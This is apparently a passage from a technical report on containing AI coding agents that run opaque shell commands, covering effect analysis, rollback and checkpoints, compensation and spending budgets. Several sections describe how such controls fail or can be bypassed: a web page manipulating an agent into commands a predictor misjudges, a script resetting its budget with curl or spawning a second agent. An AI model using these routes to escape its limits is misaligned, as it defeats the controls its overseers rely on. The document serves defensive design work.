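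*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a system that combines an analysis of the shell language with descriptions of common commands. SaSh uses *symbolic execution*, which means it steps through a script with symbols in place of unknown values and records what must be true of them on each path. In the Steam script, it follows one path on which `cd` succeeds and another on which it fails. On the failing path the folder name is empty, so the argument of `rm` becomes `/*`. The description of `rm` specifies that the command deletes its arguments, and a solver confirms that this path is possible. SaSh took 4.8 seconds to report the bug in the full 450-line updater, where 83 branching points separate the faulty line from the deletion.

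In tests on 61 real scripts, SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs and raised no false alarms about those bugs in the repaired versions. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects. The bug it missed was in a script that deletes a folder supplied by the user, which is sometimes what the user wants. No analysis of effects alone can determine whether the deletion is a bug, because that depends on what the user meant.

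These results are strong for catching accidents, but they don't provide the missing declaration. SaSh is deliberately optimistic. It assumes that a command either succeeds or fails as a whole, and it considers failure only where the script has an explicit branch. By default it follows most loops for only three rounds. It ignores signal handlers, and it analyses text run as code only if the full text is known in advance. Lazarek and colleagues chose these limits because almost any script could do damage in some environment, and warning about every such possibility would make the real bugs hard to find. These limits help a developer looking for mistakes, but a runtime that must guarantee an invariant has to cover the cases SaSh skips.

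When SaSh has no description of a command, it uses an empty one and continues the analysis as if the command had no effects. ClampAI's kernel also treats an empty list of effects as no effects. A sound analysis would have to assume that an unfamiliar command could have any effect, and a runtime relying on that analysis would then refuse most scripts that contain such a command.

### Describing the commands

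Experts wrote SaSh's command descriptions by hand, as they did for several earlier systems. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) shows the gaps in such collections using a four-command script from a popular web library. The script clears a folder, copies a file, shrinks it and compresses it. Each of four existing analysis systems lacked a description for at least one of these commands, so none could analyse the script.

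Handwritten descriptions can also be wrong. PaSh, a system that runs parts of scripts in parallel, included a description of the search command `grep` as always handling each input line independently. This is false with the `-c` option, which counts matching lines. The error did no harm in PaSh's own tests because none of them used that option.

Caruca produces descriptions automatically, by running each command many times and recording what happens:

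1. A language model reads the command's manual and lists its options and the kinds of argument it accepts.
2. The system generates many combinations of options, arguments and starting files. For `rm` there are 8,749,056.
3. It runs each combination in isolation, traces the command's requests to the operating system and compares the files before and after.
4. Fixed rules turn these records into a description, such as "if the path is a file, `rm` deletes it".

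Caruca produced correct descriptions for 59 of the 60 commands for which earlier systems provided a comparison. It failed on `git`, the version-control program, because its model of starting files doesn't include a populated repository. This gap matters for coding agents, which use `git` heavily.

To estimate coverage, Lamprou and colleagues collected 666,468 command invocations from public shell scripts. Caruca had run exactly the same invocation for 10% of them. The figure rises to 97.78% if invocations count as equivalent when they differ only in details such as the order of options, the path or the text of an argument. Ignoring differences in argument text has the largest effect, raising the figure from 18% to 94% when applied to all commands. But the researchers warn that this isn't valid for commands such as `xargs`, which runs whatever program its arguments name. When they ignored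 these differences only for commands that use text for printing or filtering, Caruca matched 236,048 invocations, or about 35%.

The 97.78% therefore measures the share of real invocations that resemble one Caruca tested, not the probability that a prediction is correct. Testing also can't prove that its predictions are always correct. As Lamprou and colleagues point out, if `rm` wrote an extra file whenever it received five paths, Caruca could miss this after testing it with fewer. The system doesn't vary environment variables, which can change a command's behaviour, and its traces focus on file activity, so the descriptions don't cover what a command sends over the network. The first step also relies on a language model, which described the options and arguments of 116 out of 120 commands without error.

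### Predictions by a language model and lists of permitted commands

A runtime could also use a language model to predict what a command will do, and submit the prediction as the declared effects. The model may do better than a fixed collection of descriptions, because it can recognise programs missing from the collection and read a script's comments. But its prediction is a guess, and the proof doesn't check whether it is correct. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, argues that total confidence in a language model's output may be impossible, so the shell is designed to let mistakes be undone.

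Even a low error rate makes at least one error likely over a long task. Suppose a model predicts each command's effects correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it predicts all of 200 commands correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most errors may be harmless, but a single error can violate an invariant.

The 99% figure would also apply only to commands like those in the test. An agent manipulated by a malicious web page might propose the very commands that the predictor gets wrong, and the error rate on those could be close to 100%. Relying on the prediction would also add a language model to the trusted base, which Moon and Varshney's proof avoids.

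Blocking a command because a model predicts harm is safer than allowing one because it predicts none. If the runtime already confines commands in some other way, a model that blocks suspicious ones can reduce accidents without weakening the existing guarantee, although it will also block some useful commands.

A command's name can be checked exactly against a list of permitted names, but the name doesn't determine the command's effects. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each one. `python` runs any program it receives. Even a usually harmless name such as `ls` can start a different program if an alias or the search path has changed. Filters that match the text of commands have also missed harmful actions in tests, including Koomullil's.

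A developer can turn such a list into a guarantee by specifying much more than command names. The runtime would start a particular copy of each program without a shell, in a fixed environment, and accept only arguments whose effects someone has described soundly. It could then allow `ls` with one folder name and refuse `find` with any option that deletes files or starts programs. The agent would lose the loops, pipelines and improvised scripts that make a shell useful, and each permitted command would work much like a typed tool.

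## Why can an arbitrary command not be rolled back?

A text editor can undo hundreds of changes in a row because it either knows how to reverse each change or has kept the earlier text. A runtime that passes a command like `sh cleanup.sh` to the shell may have no way to reverse the script's changes and no copy of the earlier state. If it can't tell beforehand what the script will do, it therefore may not be able to let the script run and undo the damage afterwards.

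### Inverses and saved copies

A runtime can undo an action by applying its inverse, a second action that cancels the first. If an action adds 5 to a counter, subtracting 5 undoes it. This requires a record of what the action did, but not of the counter's earlier value. The alternative is to save a copy of the data before the action and restore it afterwards. This works without a record of what the action did, as long as the runtime copied the right data in time.

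Some actions have no inverse. If an action sets x to 0, the result is the same whether x was 5 or 7, so no function can recover the old value from the result alone. In general, an action f has an inverse only if it never takes two different states to the same state. Saving the old state s solves this, because the pair (f(s), s) includes the state to restore.

Three of the seven operations that ClampAI allows in a declared effect (set, remove and delete) discard information in this way:

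| Declared effect | How to undo it | What the runtime must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Increment or decrement x by 5 | Subtract or add 5 | Nothing |
| Multiply x by 0.9 | Divide by 0.9 | Nothing, if small rounding errors don't matter |
| Append "a" to a list | Drop the last item | Nothing |
| Set x to 0 | Put the old value back | The old value |
| Remove "a" from a list | Insert "a" again | Its position |
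| Delete x | Create x again | The old value |

Even simple operations can be hard or impossible to undo. Multiplying by 0 has no inverse. If an action appends "a" to the list ["a", "b"], undoing it with Python's `remove` deletes the first "a" and leaves ["b", "a"]. ClampAI has a module for computing inverse effects, but its rollback function avoids these problems by taking the earlier dictionary as input and returning it.

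The two methods also give different results when someone else changes the same data. Suppose a counter is at 10, the agent adds 5, and a coworker then adds 2, making 17. Subtracting 5 gives 12 and keeps the coworker's change, while restoring the saved copy gives 10 and loses it.

Shell commands rarely have usable inverses. `rm customers.db` has none, because the result is the same whatever the file contained. Renaming the file back undoes `mv draft.txt report.txt` only if `report.txt` did not already exist, because `mv` normally overwrites an existing file. For an opaque command, the runtime can't even identify which inverse it would need. It therefore needs a saved copy of whatever the command changes, which requires determining in advance where the command will write, copying everything the command can reach, or catching each change as it happens.

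### A rollback that restores only the model

ClampAI's rollback theorem is rollback(execute(s, a)) = s, for any action a that the developer has flagged as reversible. A developer could set this flag for `sh cleanup.sh` and declare no effects, even though the script deletes the customer database.

| Moment | Modelled state | Disk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the script | customers_db_exists: true | The file exists |
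| After the script | customers_db_exists: true | The file is gone |
| After rollback | customers_db_exists: true | The file is gone |

If the list of effects is empty, execute(s, a) = s, so the rollback has nothing to change and the equation holds. Once the function has refunded the cost, the kernel's state and remaining budget are the same as if the script had never run. The theorem is true here, but it doesn't help the user, because the rollback doesn't restore the file.

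Even if an action correctly declares that it deleted `old.csv`, rolling it back only marks the file as present and does not restore it, just as rolling back the sent email only lowered the counter. To recover the file, a developer has to write code that saves its contents before the deletion and puts them back during rollback.

### What coding agents save

Several coding agents include such code, usually under the name *checkpoints*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and lets the user rewind to it. As of September 2026, Anthropic's documentation states that "checkpointing does not track files modified by bash commands" and that rewinding cannot undo those changes. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build themselves, states that checkpointing tracks only changes made through the Write, Edit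 and NotebookEdit tools.

A typed editing tool receives the file's path before it writes, so it can save the old version first. If the agent makes the same edit with an opaque shell command such as `sed -i`, the path is somewhere inside the command's text, and Claude Code saves no old version to restore.

Claude Code's rewind menu offers to restore code only if the agent made tracked edits after the chosen point. If the agent changed files only through bash, the user can still rewind the conversation, but this removes the agent's record of the commands and leaves their changes on disk. Rewinding also doesn't restore edits made by most subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or files that are symbolic or hard links.

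Other products have similar limits. Tabnine's command-line agent does not create a checkpoint when a shell command modifies files, and it creates none at all in the mode where tools run without waiting for approval. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the list of agent edits that a user can keep or undo in the code editor VS Code leaves out changes made through terminal commands and scripts. Microsoft recommends using version control to inspect those changes.

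Copying more of the disk avoids the need to know what a command does. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, takes a snapshot of the workspace each time the user enters a prompt, before it acts. GitHub warns that rewinding to a snapshot also reverts "any manual edits, and changes resulting from shell commands". Rewinding also deletes any file created since the snapshot, even one the user made by hand. The coworker's 2 was lost in the same way in the counter example. The documentation is not entirely consistent, because a later passage on the same page mentions restoring only the files that Copilot changed.

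After every tool use, including commands, Salesforce's Agentforce creates a checkpoint in a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include connected databases as well as project files, so a rollback can restore data that a copy of the project folder would miss.

Hermes, an agent by Nous Research, is designed to save a copy only when one is needed. It makes a checkpoint before its file tools run and before commands on a fixed list of destructive ones, such as `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. This approach again depends on predicting a command's effects from its text. `sh cleanup.sh` is not on the list, so it doesn't trigger a checkpoint even if the script consists of a single `rm`. Hermes also makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn. If the agent writes a report and then deletes it in the same turn,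 the checkpoint may predate the report.

### Saving old files as they change

A runtime can undo a command's file changes without copying every file beforehand or guessing which ones the command will change. In their design for the shell NaSh, Gyawali and colleagues propose an *inverse overlay*, a file system layer that keeps the old version of each file when a command modifies it. The command changes the real files directly. If `cleanup.sh` deletes `customers.db`, the deletion triggers the save, so nobody has to know in advance that the script will touch that file. To undo the command, the shell copies the old versions back.

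An ordinary overlay keeps the new versions of files in a separate layer until the user accepts them. Other programs can't see the changes before then, and the user can't undo them afterwards. An inverse overlay keeps the old versions instead, so the user can work with the changed files for days and still reverse the command that changed them. The layers don't slow down later file access, but they take up disk space, and the shell may have to discard the oldest ones. The user can no longer undo a command once its layer has been discarded.

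Undoing an old command can also cause new damage. Suppose a command x changes a settings file and a later command y changes it again. Restoring the version from before x would erase y's change too. NaSh could detect this by giving each file a version number and comparing the numbers before restoring it. The conflict is harder to detect when x installs a software package and y installs another that depends on it. Undoing only x leaves the second package without its dependency, even if the two commands changed no file in common. Gyawali and colleagues expect that detecting such conflicts would require recording which files each program reads, along with hints from the applications. NaSh leaves the user to resolve the conflicts.

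Restoring files does not reverse every change on the machine. If a script changes a server's settings file and restarts the server, putting the old file back has no effect until the server reads it again. Any requests the server handled in the meantime followed the new settings.

### Effects that have left the machine

Restoring a machine from a saved copy doesn't undo a command's effects on other systems, such as an email it sent or a bank payment it made. If a command publishes a software package, other people may install it before anyone notices a mistake, and restoring the publisher's disk doesn't change their machines. Restoring can even make matters worse when a script pays a $500 invoice and records the payment in a local file. If the runtime restores the files to repair other damage, it also erases that record, and the script may pay the invoice again the next time it runs.

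| Moment | Local record of the invoice | Total the bank has sent |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime saves a copy | Unpaid | $0 |
| The script pays | Paid | $500 |
| The runtime restores the copy | Unpaid | $500 |
| The agent reads the record and pays again | Paid | $1,000 |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes research on this kind of failure. A simple restore can repeat an outside effect, as in the table, or bring back a permission that should have expired. The remedy in that research is to record irreversible effects and check the record when restoring. The record has to be stored outside the restored copy, or the restore would erase it.

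Researchers who study crash recovery call this the *output commit problem*. A system that may return to an earlier state has to hold each outgoing message until no recovery can undo the state that produced it. An agent's runtime, for example, would hold an email until the user had decided to keep the work that led to it. But a runtime that monitors only when `sh cleanup.sh` starts and finishes can't detect that the script is sending an email, so it can't hold it. Many messages also can't be held because the script needs the reply to continue.

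NaSh blocks outside effects by default, running commands without access to the network or other running programs unless the user gives permission. The permission is all or nothing, so a script that needs the network to download a public dataset could also use it to send a payment. Asking the user about each request separately would be safer, but the shell can't identify requests by watching the program's calls to the operating system, because encryption hides the requests' content. Gyawali and colleagues suggest limiting commands to a few accepted tools for making requests, such as `curl`, because the shell can read their arguments.

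They also suggest a way to avoid interrupting the user at every request. The shell would skip a request and all the code that depends on its result, run everything else, and ask only when no other work remains. In one data-analysis script with four requests, the user would see a single prompt.

### Compensation

When an effect can't be undone, a new action may still compensate for it. Database researchers developed this idea for long transactions, and the usual reference is a 1987 paper on *sagas* by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga is a sequence of steps, each with a compensating action prepared in advance. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

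Suppose an agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $200, and then finds that no rental car is available. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps a $50 cancellation fee, the traveller has no bookings and is $50 poorer. That may be acceptable, but it does not restore the state from before the agent booked the flight.

Compensation depends on knowing which steps happened. If a script meant to send 50 emails crashes partway through, someone has to find out who received one before sending a correction, but the runtime detects only that the script failed. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, applies sagas to language-model agents by having the model write the compensating actions while planning the workflow. According to Ding and colleagues, this approach assumes that compensating actions exist and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state, assumptions that fail for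 irreversible effects.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the same ideas to sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (here, changes nothing outside the agent) | Read a file, query a database | Nothing |
| Reversible | Create a file, set a flag | The exact inverse |
| Compensable | Send an email, book a ticket | A correction, or a cancellation with a fee |
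| Irreversible | Settle a payment, delete the only copy of some data | Nothing is enough |

They argue that a better model can't remove the problems in the last two rows, because even an agent that plans better can't unsend an email. Developers can reduce these problems only by changing the tools or postponing irreversible steps.

The classes help when someone can assign them in advance. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for handling users who change their instructions mid-task. The method goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and continues from there. It did about as well as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The test used simulated tools, each labeled with its class.

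No single label fits bash. `ls` changes nothing, `rm` on the only copy of a file is irreversible, and `sh cleanup.sh` could belong to any class. The same deletion would be reversible if a backup existed. Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's available tools in the first two classes. For an agent with only bash, the ratio is 0 or 1, depending on the label. A cautious developer has to label bash irreversible, which makes the ratio 0 even if the agent only ever lists folders.

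The ratio can also mislead in the other direction because it counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with nine harmless tools and bash has a ratio of 0.9, for which Zhai and colleagues' formula predicts at least 10 actions with unavoidable costs in 100 calls. If half the calls go to bash, up to 50 could have such costs.

A runtime could instead block any action that it has no way to undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind for agents that serve airline, retail and telecom customers. An expert writes down how to reverse each tool's action, and each reversal gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, compensation scores lower the more it loses, and irreversible actions and outside side effects score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the check blocks anything below 0.80. For example,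 if the expert is fully confident in cancellation as the way to reverse a booking but sets its loss at 0.3, the cancellation scores 0.7 and the check blocks the booking.

POLAR raised the average task score in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain, with the largest gains for weaker models on airline tasks, but often lowered it for stronger models. The score measures completed tasks, not how much harm the check prevented. Kang and colleagues also describe the planned reversal as "not proof that recovery will succeed", because the expert's description could be wrong. An arbitrary shell command has no such description, so a check built on this rule would have to refuse it, as the havoc check does.

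### Building undo into services

The services that agents call could make more actions reversible. Gyawali and colleagues propose that developers provide an "undo" routine alongside each operation a service offers. The service's reply would include an *undo context* with the information needed to reverse the operation and any limits on doing so. Some services might allow an undo only for a certain time, others might reverse the action but keep the payment, and some operations would still have no undo.

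A service that calls others would combine their limits on undoing actions. If a travel site books a flight that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a hotel room that can be cancelled within six, the site would report to the agent that the whole trip can be undone within six hours. But when an opaque script makes the booking, the reply goes to the script. Unless the script passes on the undo context, the runtime has no record of whether the booking can be undone or by when.

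Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents' memory and other lasting state, and found that 27 included some form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. They call these counts rough estimates, but a lack of searching probably doesn't explain the low number, since many of their searches targeted rollback and related topics. The 27 works also cover three different abilities: correcting the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three.

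None of the 27 works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues propose testing this by corrupting an agent's state and measuring how much it recovers. They say the test must treat reversible and irreversible effects separately, because an agent's memory can look correct after a restore even though the agent has made the same payment twice.

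## What does a budget still guarantee when the command is opaque?

Suppose the user gives the agent in the customer folder a budget of $10, and each shell command costs $0.50. The runtime checks that at least $0.50 remains and deducts it before starting `sh cleanup.sh`. This check doesn't depend on what the script does, because the budget limits a number that the runtime itself keeps. ClampAI's table of guarantees therefore lists the budget limit as proven even for opaque commands.

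The rule for havoc gives the same result. Let B be the budget, let *spent* be the total charged so far, and let x stand for everything the command might change. If x does not include *spent*, then:

wp(havoc(x), spent ≤ B) = ∀x. (spent ≤ B) = (spent ≤ B)

The condition doesn't mention x, so it holds after the command if and only if it held before. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rule about `customers.db` because the command could change that file.

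### The limit on charges and on commands

Let B be the budget and Sₙ the total charged after n commands have run. The total starts within the budget, at S₀ = 0. The runtime allows a command with charge c only if Sₙ + c ≤ B, and then sets Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + c, so the new total is also within the budget. A refused command leaves the total unchanged. By induction, the total never exceeds B. The runtime holds a *lock* during the check and the update, so no other command can change the total between them.

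If every command costs at least m, and m is greater than zero, then n commands cost at least n × m. Since the total cannot exceed the budget B, n can be at most B/m. With a $10 budget and a minimum of $0.50 per command, at most 20 commands can run. A 21st would bring the total to at least $10.50, so the runtime blocks it.

The budget limits only commands that run. ClampAI deducts nothing from the budget for a rejected action, so an agent could keep proposing forbidden actions without getting closer to the limit, even though each proposal requires another paid call to the model. ClampAI's orchestrator, the loop that asks the model for its next action, stops after too many rejections in a row. A developer who uses only the kernel has to add a similar limit on rejections.

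### Declared and measured cost

The $0.50 is a declared cost, which means that someone set it before the command ran. It doesn't measure what the command spends. Suppose the agent runs this loop:

`for i in $(seq 10000); do curl "$API/search?page=$i"; done`

The loop sends 10,000 requests to a search service. At $0.02 a request, the service bills $200, but the runtime deducts $0.50. If all 20 commands did the same, the user would owe $4,000 while the counter showed $10.

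Some costs also continue after the command ends. One command could start ten cloud servers at $3 an hour each, which would cost $1,800 over a 60-hour weekend. If the agent had used up its budget by then, the runtime would block the command to shut them down.

The budget would limit real spending if each charge were at least as large as the most that the command could spend. A typed tool that sends one search request can spend at most $0.02, but nobody knows the maximum for an arbitrary script. ClampAI's simplest interface, which wraps a single Python function, charges 1.0 per call whatever the function does, unless the developer sets another price.

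A runtime can do better when an action has a known maximum cost. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a program that does this for model calls, whose price depends on the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the example, which uses invented prices, an agent has $0.02 to answer a support ticket:

1. The program counts 1,200 input tokens and limits the reply to 250 tokens. At the highest applicable prices, $8 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the call could cost $0.0146. The program sets this amount aside.
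2. The reply arrives with a count of the tokens used, many of them at lower prices. The measured cost is $0.01, so the program records that amount and releases the other $0.0046.
3. A second reply could also cost $0.0146. Only $0.01 remains, so the program stops before sending the request.

If a call is interrupted or its cost is uncertain, the program ends the run and leaves the money reserved, because the provider may still finish the work and charge for it. The same rule would end a run after its first opaque command, since the runtime has no way to detect whether the command made any purchases.

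Limiting the number of steps is a poor way to limit spending, even when every step is a model call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the step limits built into LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, on a task where the agent kept retrying, and compared spending with a cap of $0.0054. With the more verbose models, spending went far over the cap, reaching 1,395% of it in the worst case. Tools that added up the cost after each call still let one call go over. A program that set aside enough money before each call stayed within the cap.

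### Conditions for the proof

The minimum cost has to be positive, as it is in ClampAI. If a command cost nothing, the agent could run it forever without changing the total, and a negative cost would add money to the budget.

The number of calls a budget allows also depends on who sets the cost of each action. In ClampAI's example of a request over HTTP, the request includes both the action and its cost. If the minimum cost were 0.01, a program could declare that instead of 1 and make 100,000 calls on the sample budget instead of 1,000.

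A budget also limits an effect only if the agent has no other way to produce it that uses less of the budget. One of ClampAI's sample tool servers has a budget of 100 and deducts 10 for each file the agent writes, so the agent can write at most ten files with that tool. If the developer also gives the agent bash and deducts 0.50 per command, a single command can write thousands of files. A script could even start a second agent with its own budget.

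The command must not be able to change the counter either, or *spent* would become part of x in the calculation above. ClampAI can run as a small server on the user's machine, and one of the requests it accepts restores the full budget. A shell command running there could send that request with `curl` unless the developer had blocked access. If the runtime keeps its total only in memory, a command with permission to restart it might also get a fresh budget.

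Finally, everything that spends from the budget has to share one counter. If four worker processes each keep their own $10 counter, together they can spend $40. The same problem can arise inside one program, because each function wrapped with ClampAI's simplest interface has its own kernel and budget. ClampAI's ordinary lock covers one process, and a separate counter covers several processes on one machine, but the package doesn't support sharing a budget across machines. OpenAI's program also has a single-process lock, and OpenAI advises developers with several workers to use a shared store that checks and reserves the money in a single operation.

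### Refunds and emergency actions

Ambar guarantees that gross spending never goes down, but ClampAI refunds the charge for an action when it rolls that action back. These rules are compatible if the runtime tracks total charges G and total refunds R separately. If the runtime uses G − R to check whether a new action fits within the budget B, then G − R never exceeds B, but G can grow without limit.

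For example, an agent could run 50 commands at $0.50 each while the runtime rolled back every one. The runtime would charge $25 in total and refund all of it, so the full $10 budget would still be available. If the commands were opaque scripts that someone had wrongly flagged as reversible, their changes would remain on the disk, and no outside service would have returned any money. The limit of 20 commands would then hold only if the runtime also kept a step count that rollbacks did not reduce. A runtime can avoid the problem by refusing refunds for opaque commands.

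ClampAI's emergency actions can run no matter how much of the budget is left. Shutting down the ten cloud servers would be a sensible emergency action. If an emergency action has a positive charge and runs when the budget is empty, the total charged exceeds B. The spending limit can therefore hold for every action only if emergency actions are charged nothing or are paid for with money set aside for them. If they are charged nothing, the limit does not account for their real cost.

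Emergency actions also weaken the limit on steps. Because such an action can always run, it can run a 21st time under a limit of 20, so the proof that the agent stops no longer covers an agent that keeps choosing it. The risk is small if the action is "shut down server 7", which has no further effect once the server is off. But if the developer designates the shell itself as an emergency action, the budget guarantees nothing about opaque commands.

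### Limits measured outside the command

Operating systems and service providers can measure some of what a command uses while it runs. Linux, for example, can limit a process's processor time, so the runtime doesn't have to predict how long the command will take. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)*, a process that reaches the lower of two limits receives a warning signal, which it can catch to keep running. The system repeats the signal every second until the process reaches the higher limit, and then kills it.

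This limit applies to each process separately. If a script with a limit of 60 seconds starts 100 other processes, each has its own 60 seconds, so together they can use 6,000. A limit on elapsed time caps the total if the runtime kills every process the command started when time runs out. On a machine with eight processors, a command that lasts at most 60 seconds can use at most 8 × 60 = 480 seconds of processor time, however many processes it starts.

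The table shows who measures each resource, what happens at the limit and what the limit misses.

| Limit | Who measures it | What happens at the limit | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The operating system, usually per process | It warns the process, then kills it | Work by child processes, each with its own count |
| Memory | The operating system, per process or per group | It refuses more memory or kills a process | Memory on other machines |
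| Disk space | The file system, often per user | It refuses further writes | Deletions, and files stored elsewhere |
| Number of processes | The operating system, per user or per group | It refuses to start another | A long series of processes that run one after another |
| Elapsed time | The runtime or a timer program | It kills the command | Background processes the timer does not track, and jobs on other machines |
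| Network traffic | A firewall | It blocks further traffic | Short requests with expensive results |
| Provider's hard spending limit | The provider's billing system | The provider refuses further requests after a short delay | Charges during the delay, and purchases from other companies |
| Provider's spending alert | The provider's billing system | The provider sends a notification | All further spending |

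These limits make the step limit more useful. If the budget allows 20 commands and the machine allows each one 480 seconds of processor time, the agent can use at most 9,600 seconds (2 hours and 40 minutes) on that machine. If a firewall also limits each command to 1 GB of traffic, the total is at most 20 GB. Unlike the $10, these totals limit what the commands actually use, provided that no process outlives its command.

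A command that uses few resources can still be expensive or harmful. The request that starts an expensive cloud server may take only a few kilobytes of traffic and a fraction of a second. Deleting `customers.db` frees disk space, so a disk limit cannot prevent it.

A provider's own limit applies to the loop with 10,000 requests, because the provider counts every request, whichever program sent it. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a company can set a monthly hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project. Once recorded spending reaches the limit, further requests return an error. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement isn't immediate. A company can therefore roughly cap what a runaway script spends on OpenAI's models by giving its agent a separate project with a hard limit and an API key that works only in that project.

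If the agent shares a project with the company's customer service, the same limit can shut down that service once the agent has spent the money. The company also can't use a monthly limit to judge whether one task is worth its cost. Microsoft gives this as a reason to track costs by run, because each model call can look reasonable on its own and the monthly bill doesn't show which run caused an increase.

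A "budget" on a provider's settings page may only trigger an alert. OpenAI's project budgets used to work that way, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Requests continued to go through after a project had passed its budget. A hard limit may not stop every cost either, because a running cloud server can keep adding to the bill even if the provider refuses all new requests.

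### Reports of budget overruns

Khan collected public reports of agents that spent too much on language models. He chose 21 GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. He searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He found 167 candidates and kept the 110 that described a loss, a specific cause or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. He classed 63 of these as confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026. The other 47 were mostly acknowledged gaps in the software and requests for a budget feature.

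Khan sorted all 110 reports into eight groups by cause. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step, form the largest group with 27 reports. Another 22 concern costs that users could not see properly, 13 concern growing amounts of text sent to the model, and 13 concern storage. In 12 cases the framework had no working overall budget, and in 11 the problem arose when one agent delegated work to others. Six reports concern provider settings that the framework silently ignored, and six concern the high cost of images and other media.

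These group sizes are rough. Khan and a second rater agreed well on whether a report was a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less on the cause (kappa of 0.44), partly because many incidents had several causes. For example, an agent may retry a request because the framework ignored the setting that limits retries.

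A loop in the feature that shortens long conversations cost one Claude Code user $235 in four days. The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, also by a single user. In another case, a component meant to observe an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in one call. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within days, but only after someone had lost money.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects that had reported them. As a check, he examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget-related search terms and found relevant reports in 12. One person classified everything in that check, often from only a title and first comment. The catalogue does show that overruns recur across independently developed software, even for model calls, which are much easier to price in advance than an arbitrary script.

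### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Khan also built a budget in the programming language Rust to prevent some of these failures. It uses *affine types*, which let a program use a value at most once. If the program splits a $10 budget into $6 for one agent and $4 for another, it can no longer use the original $10 budget. Code that tries to copy the budget, spend it twice or use it after the split does not compile, so the developer finds the mistake before running the program.

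He tested this on a common error in which several agents check a shared balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Three agents each made a model call that cost 23 units, where a unit is $0.00001. The program estimated each call at 31 units to be safe.

| Program | Budget | Calls that ran | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
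| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The program without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, and the others never did. With a total budget of 60 units, the Rust program gave each agent 20, which was less than the estimated 31 per call, so it refused all three calls. The Python program with a lock had enough budget for one. Splitting the budget prevented overspending but also blocked a call that the whole budget could have covered.

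The Rust compiler rejects the faulty version, whereas a Python developer has to remember the lock. With only one agent, Rust had no advantage, and a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did equally well. Khan also found that none of the 21 projects in his catalogue was written in Rust. He later connected the budget to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave it 40 tasks and a $0.05 limit. It completed 22 for $0.0404 and refused the other 18.

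The types protect the arithmetic but don't ensure that the amounts are correct. Khan's spending limit assumes that the estimate is high enough, that prices don't change during the run, and that the provider reports usage truthfully. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which can cost far more than the visible answer and can break the output limit the estimate relies on. To allow for uncertainty, the default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so it may refuse calls that the user could afford.

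Khan simulated a provider that underreported usage. The budget held in all 1,000 runs under truthful reporting, but 666 runs exceeded it when the provider reported only half of the real usage. When the provider reported one fifth, every run went over, by an average of 138% of the budget. Checking the real bill after every third call reduced this to 593 runs, with an average overrun of 23%. The program could not detect the error from its own records, because it added up the reported amounts correctly.

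The compiler also doesn't check anything outside the Rust program's own code. If that program starts a shell, a command in the shell can read an API key from a settings file and call a paid service without using the budget.

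## Can a budget limit harm as well as spending?

Suppose an agent runs n commands, and no single command can do more than h dollars' worth of harm. Then:

total harm ≤ n × h

A $10 budget at $0.50 per command limits an agent to 20 commands (n), but it doesn't affect how much harm each command can do (h), which depends on what the command can access.

Suppose two agents have the same budget. One can reach only a scratch folder of temporary files that would cost $200 to recreate. The other can reach a production database, which holds the live data a company runs on, and losing it would cost $500,000.

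| | Agent with the scratch folder | Agent with the production database |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 | $10 |
| Most commands it can run | 20 | 20 |
| Worst harm from one command | $200 | $500,000 |
| Limit on total harm | $4,000 | $10,000,000 |

The $10 million figure overstates the danger, since the agent can't destroy the same database 20 times. But the first command could still do $500,000 of damage and leave $9.50 in the budget.

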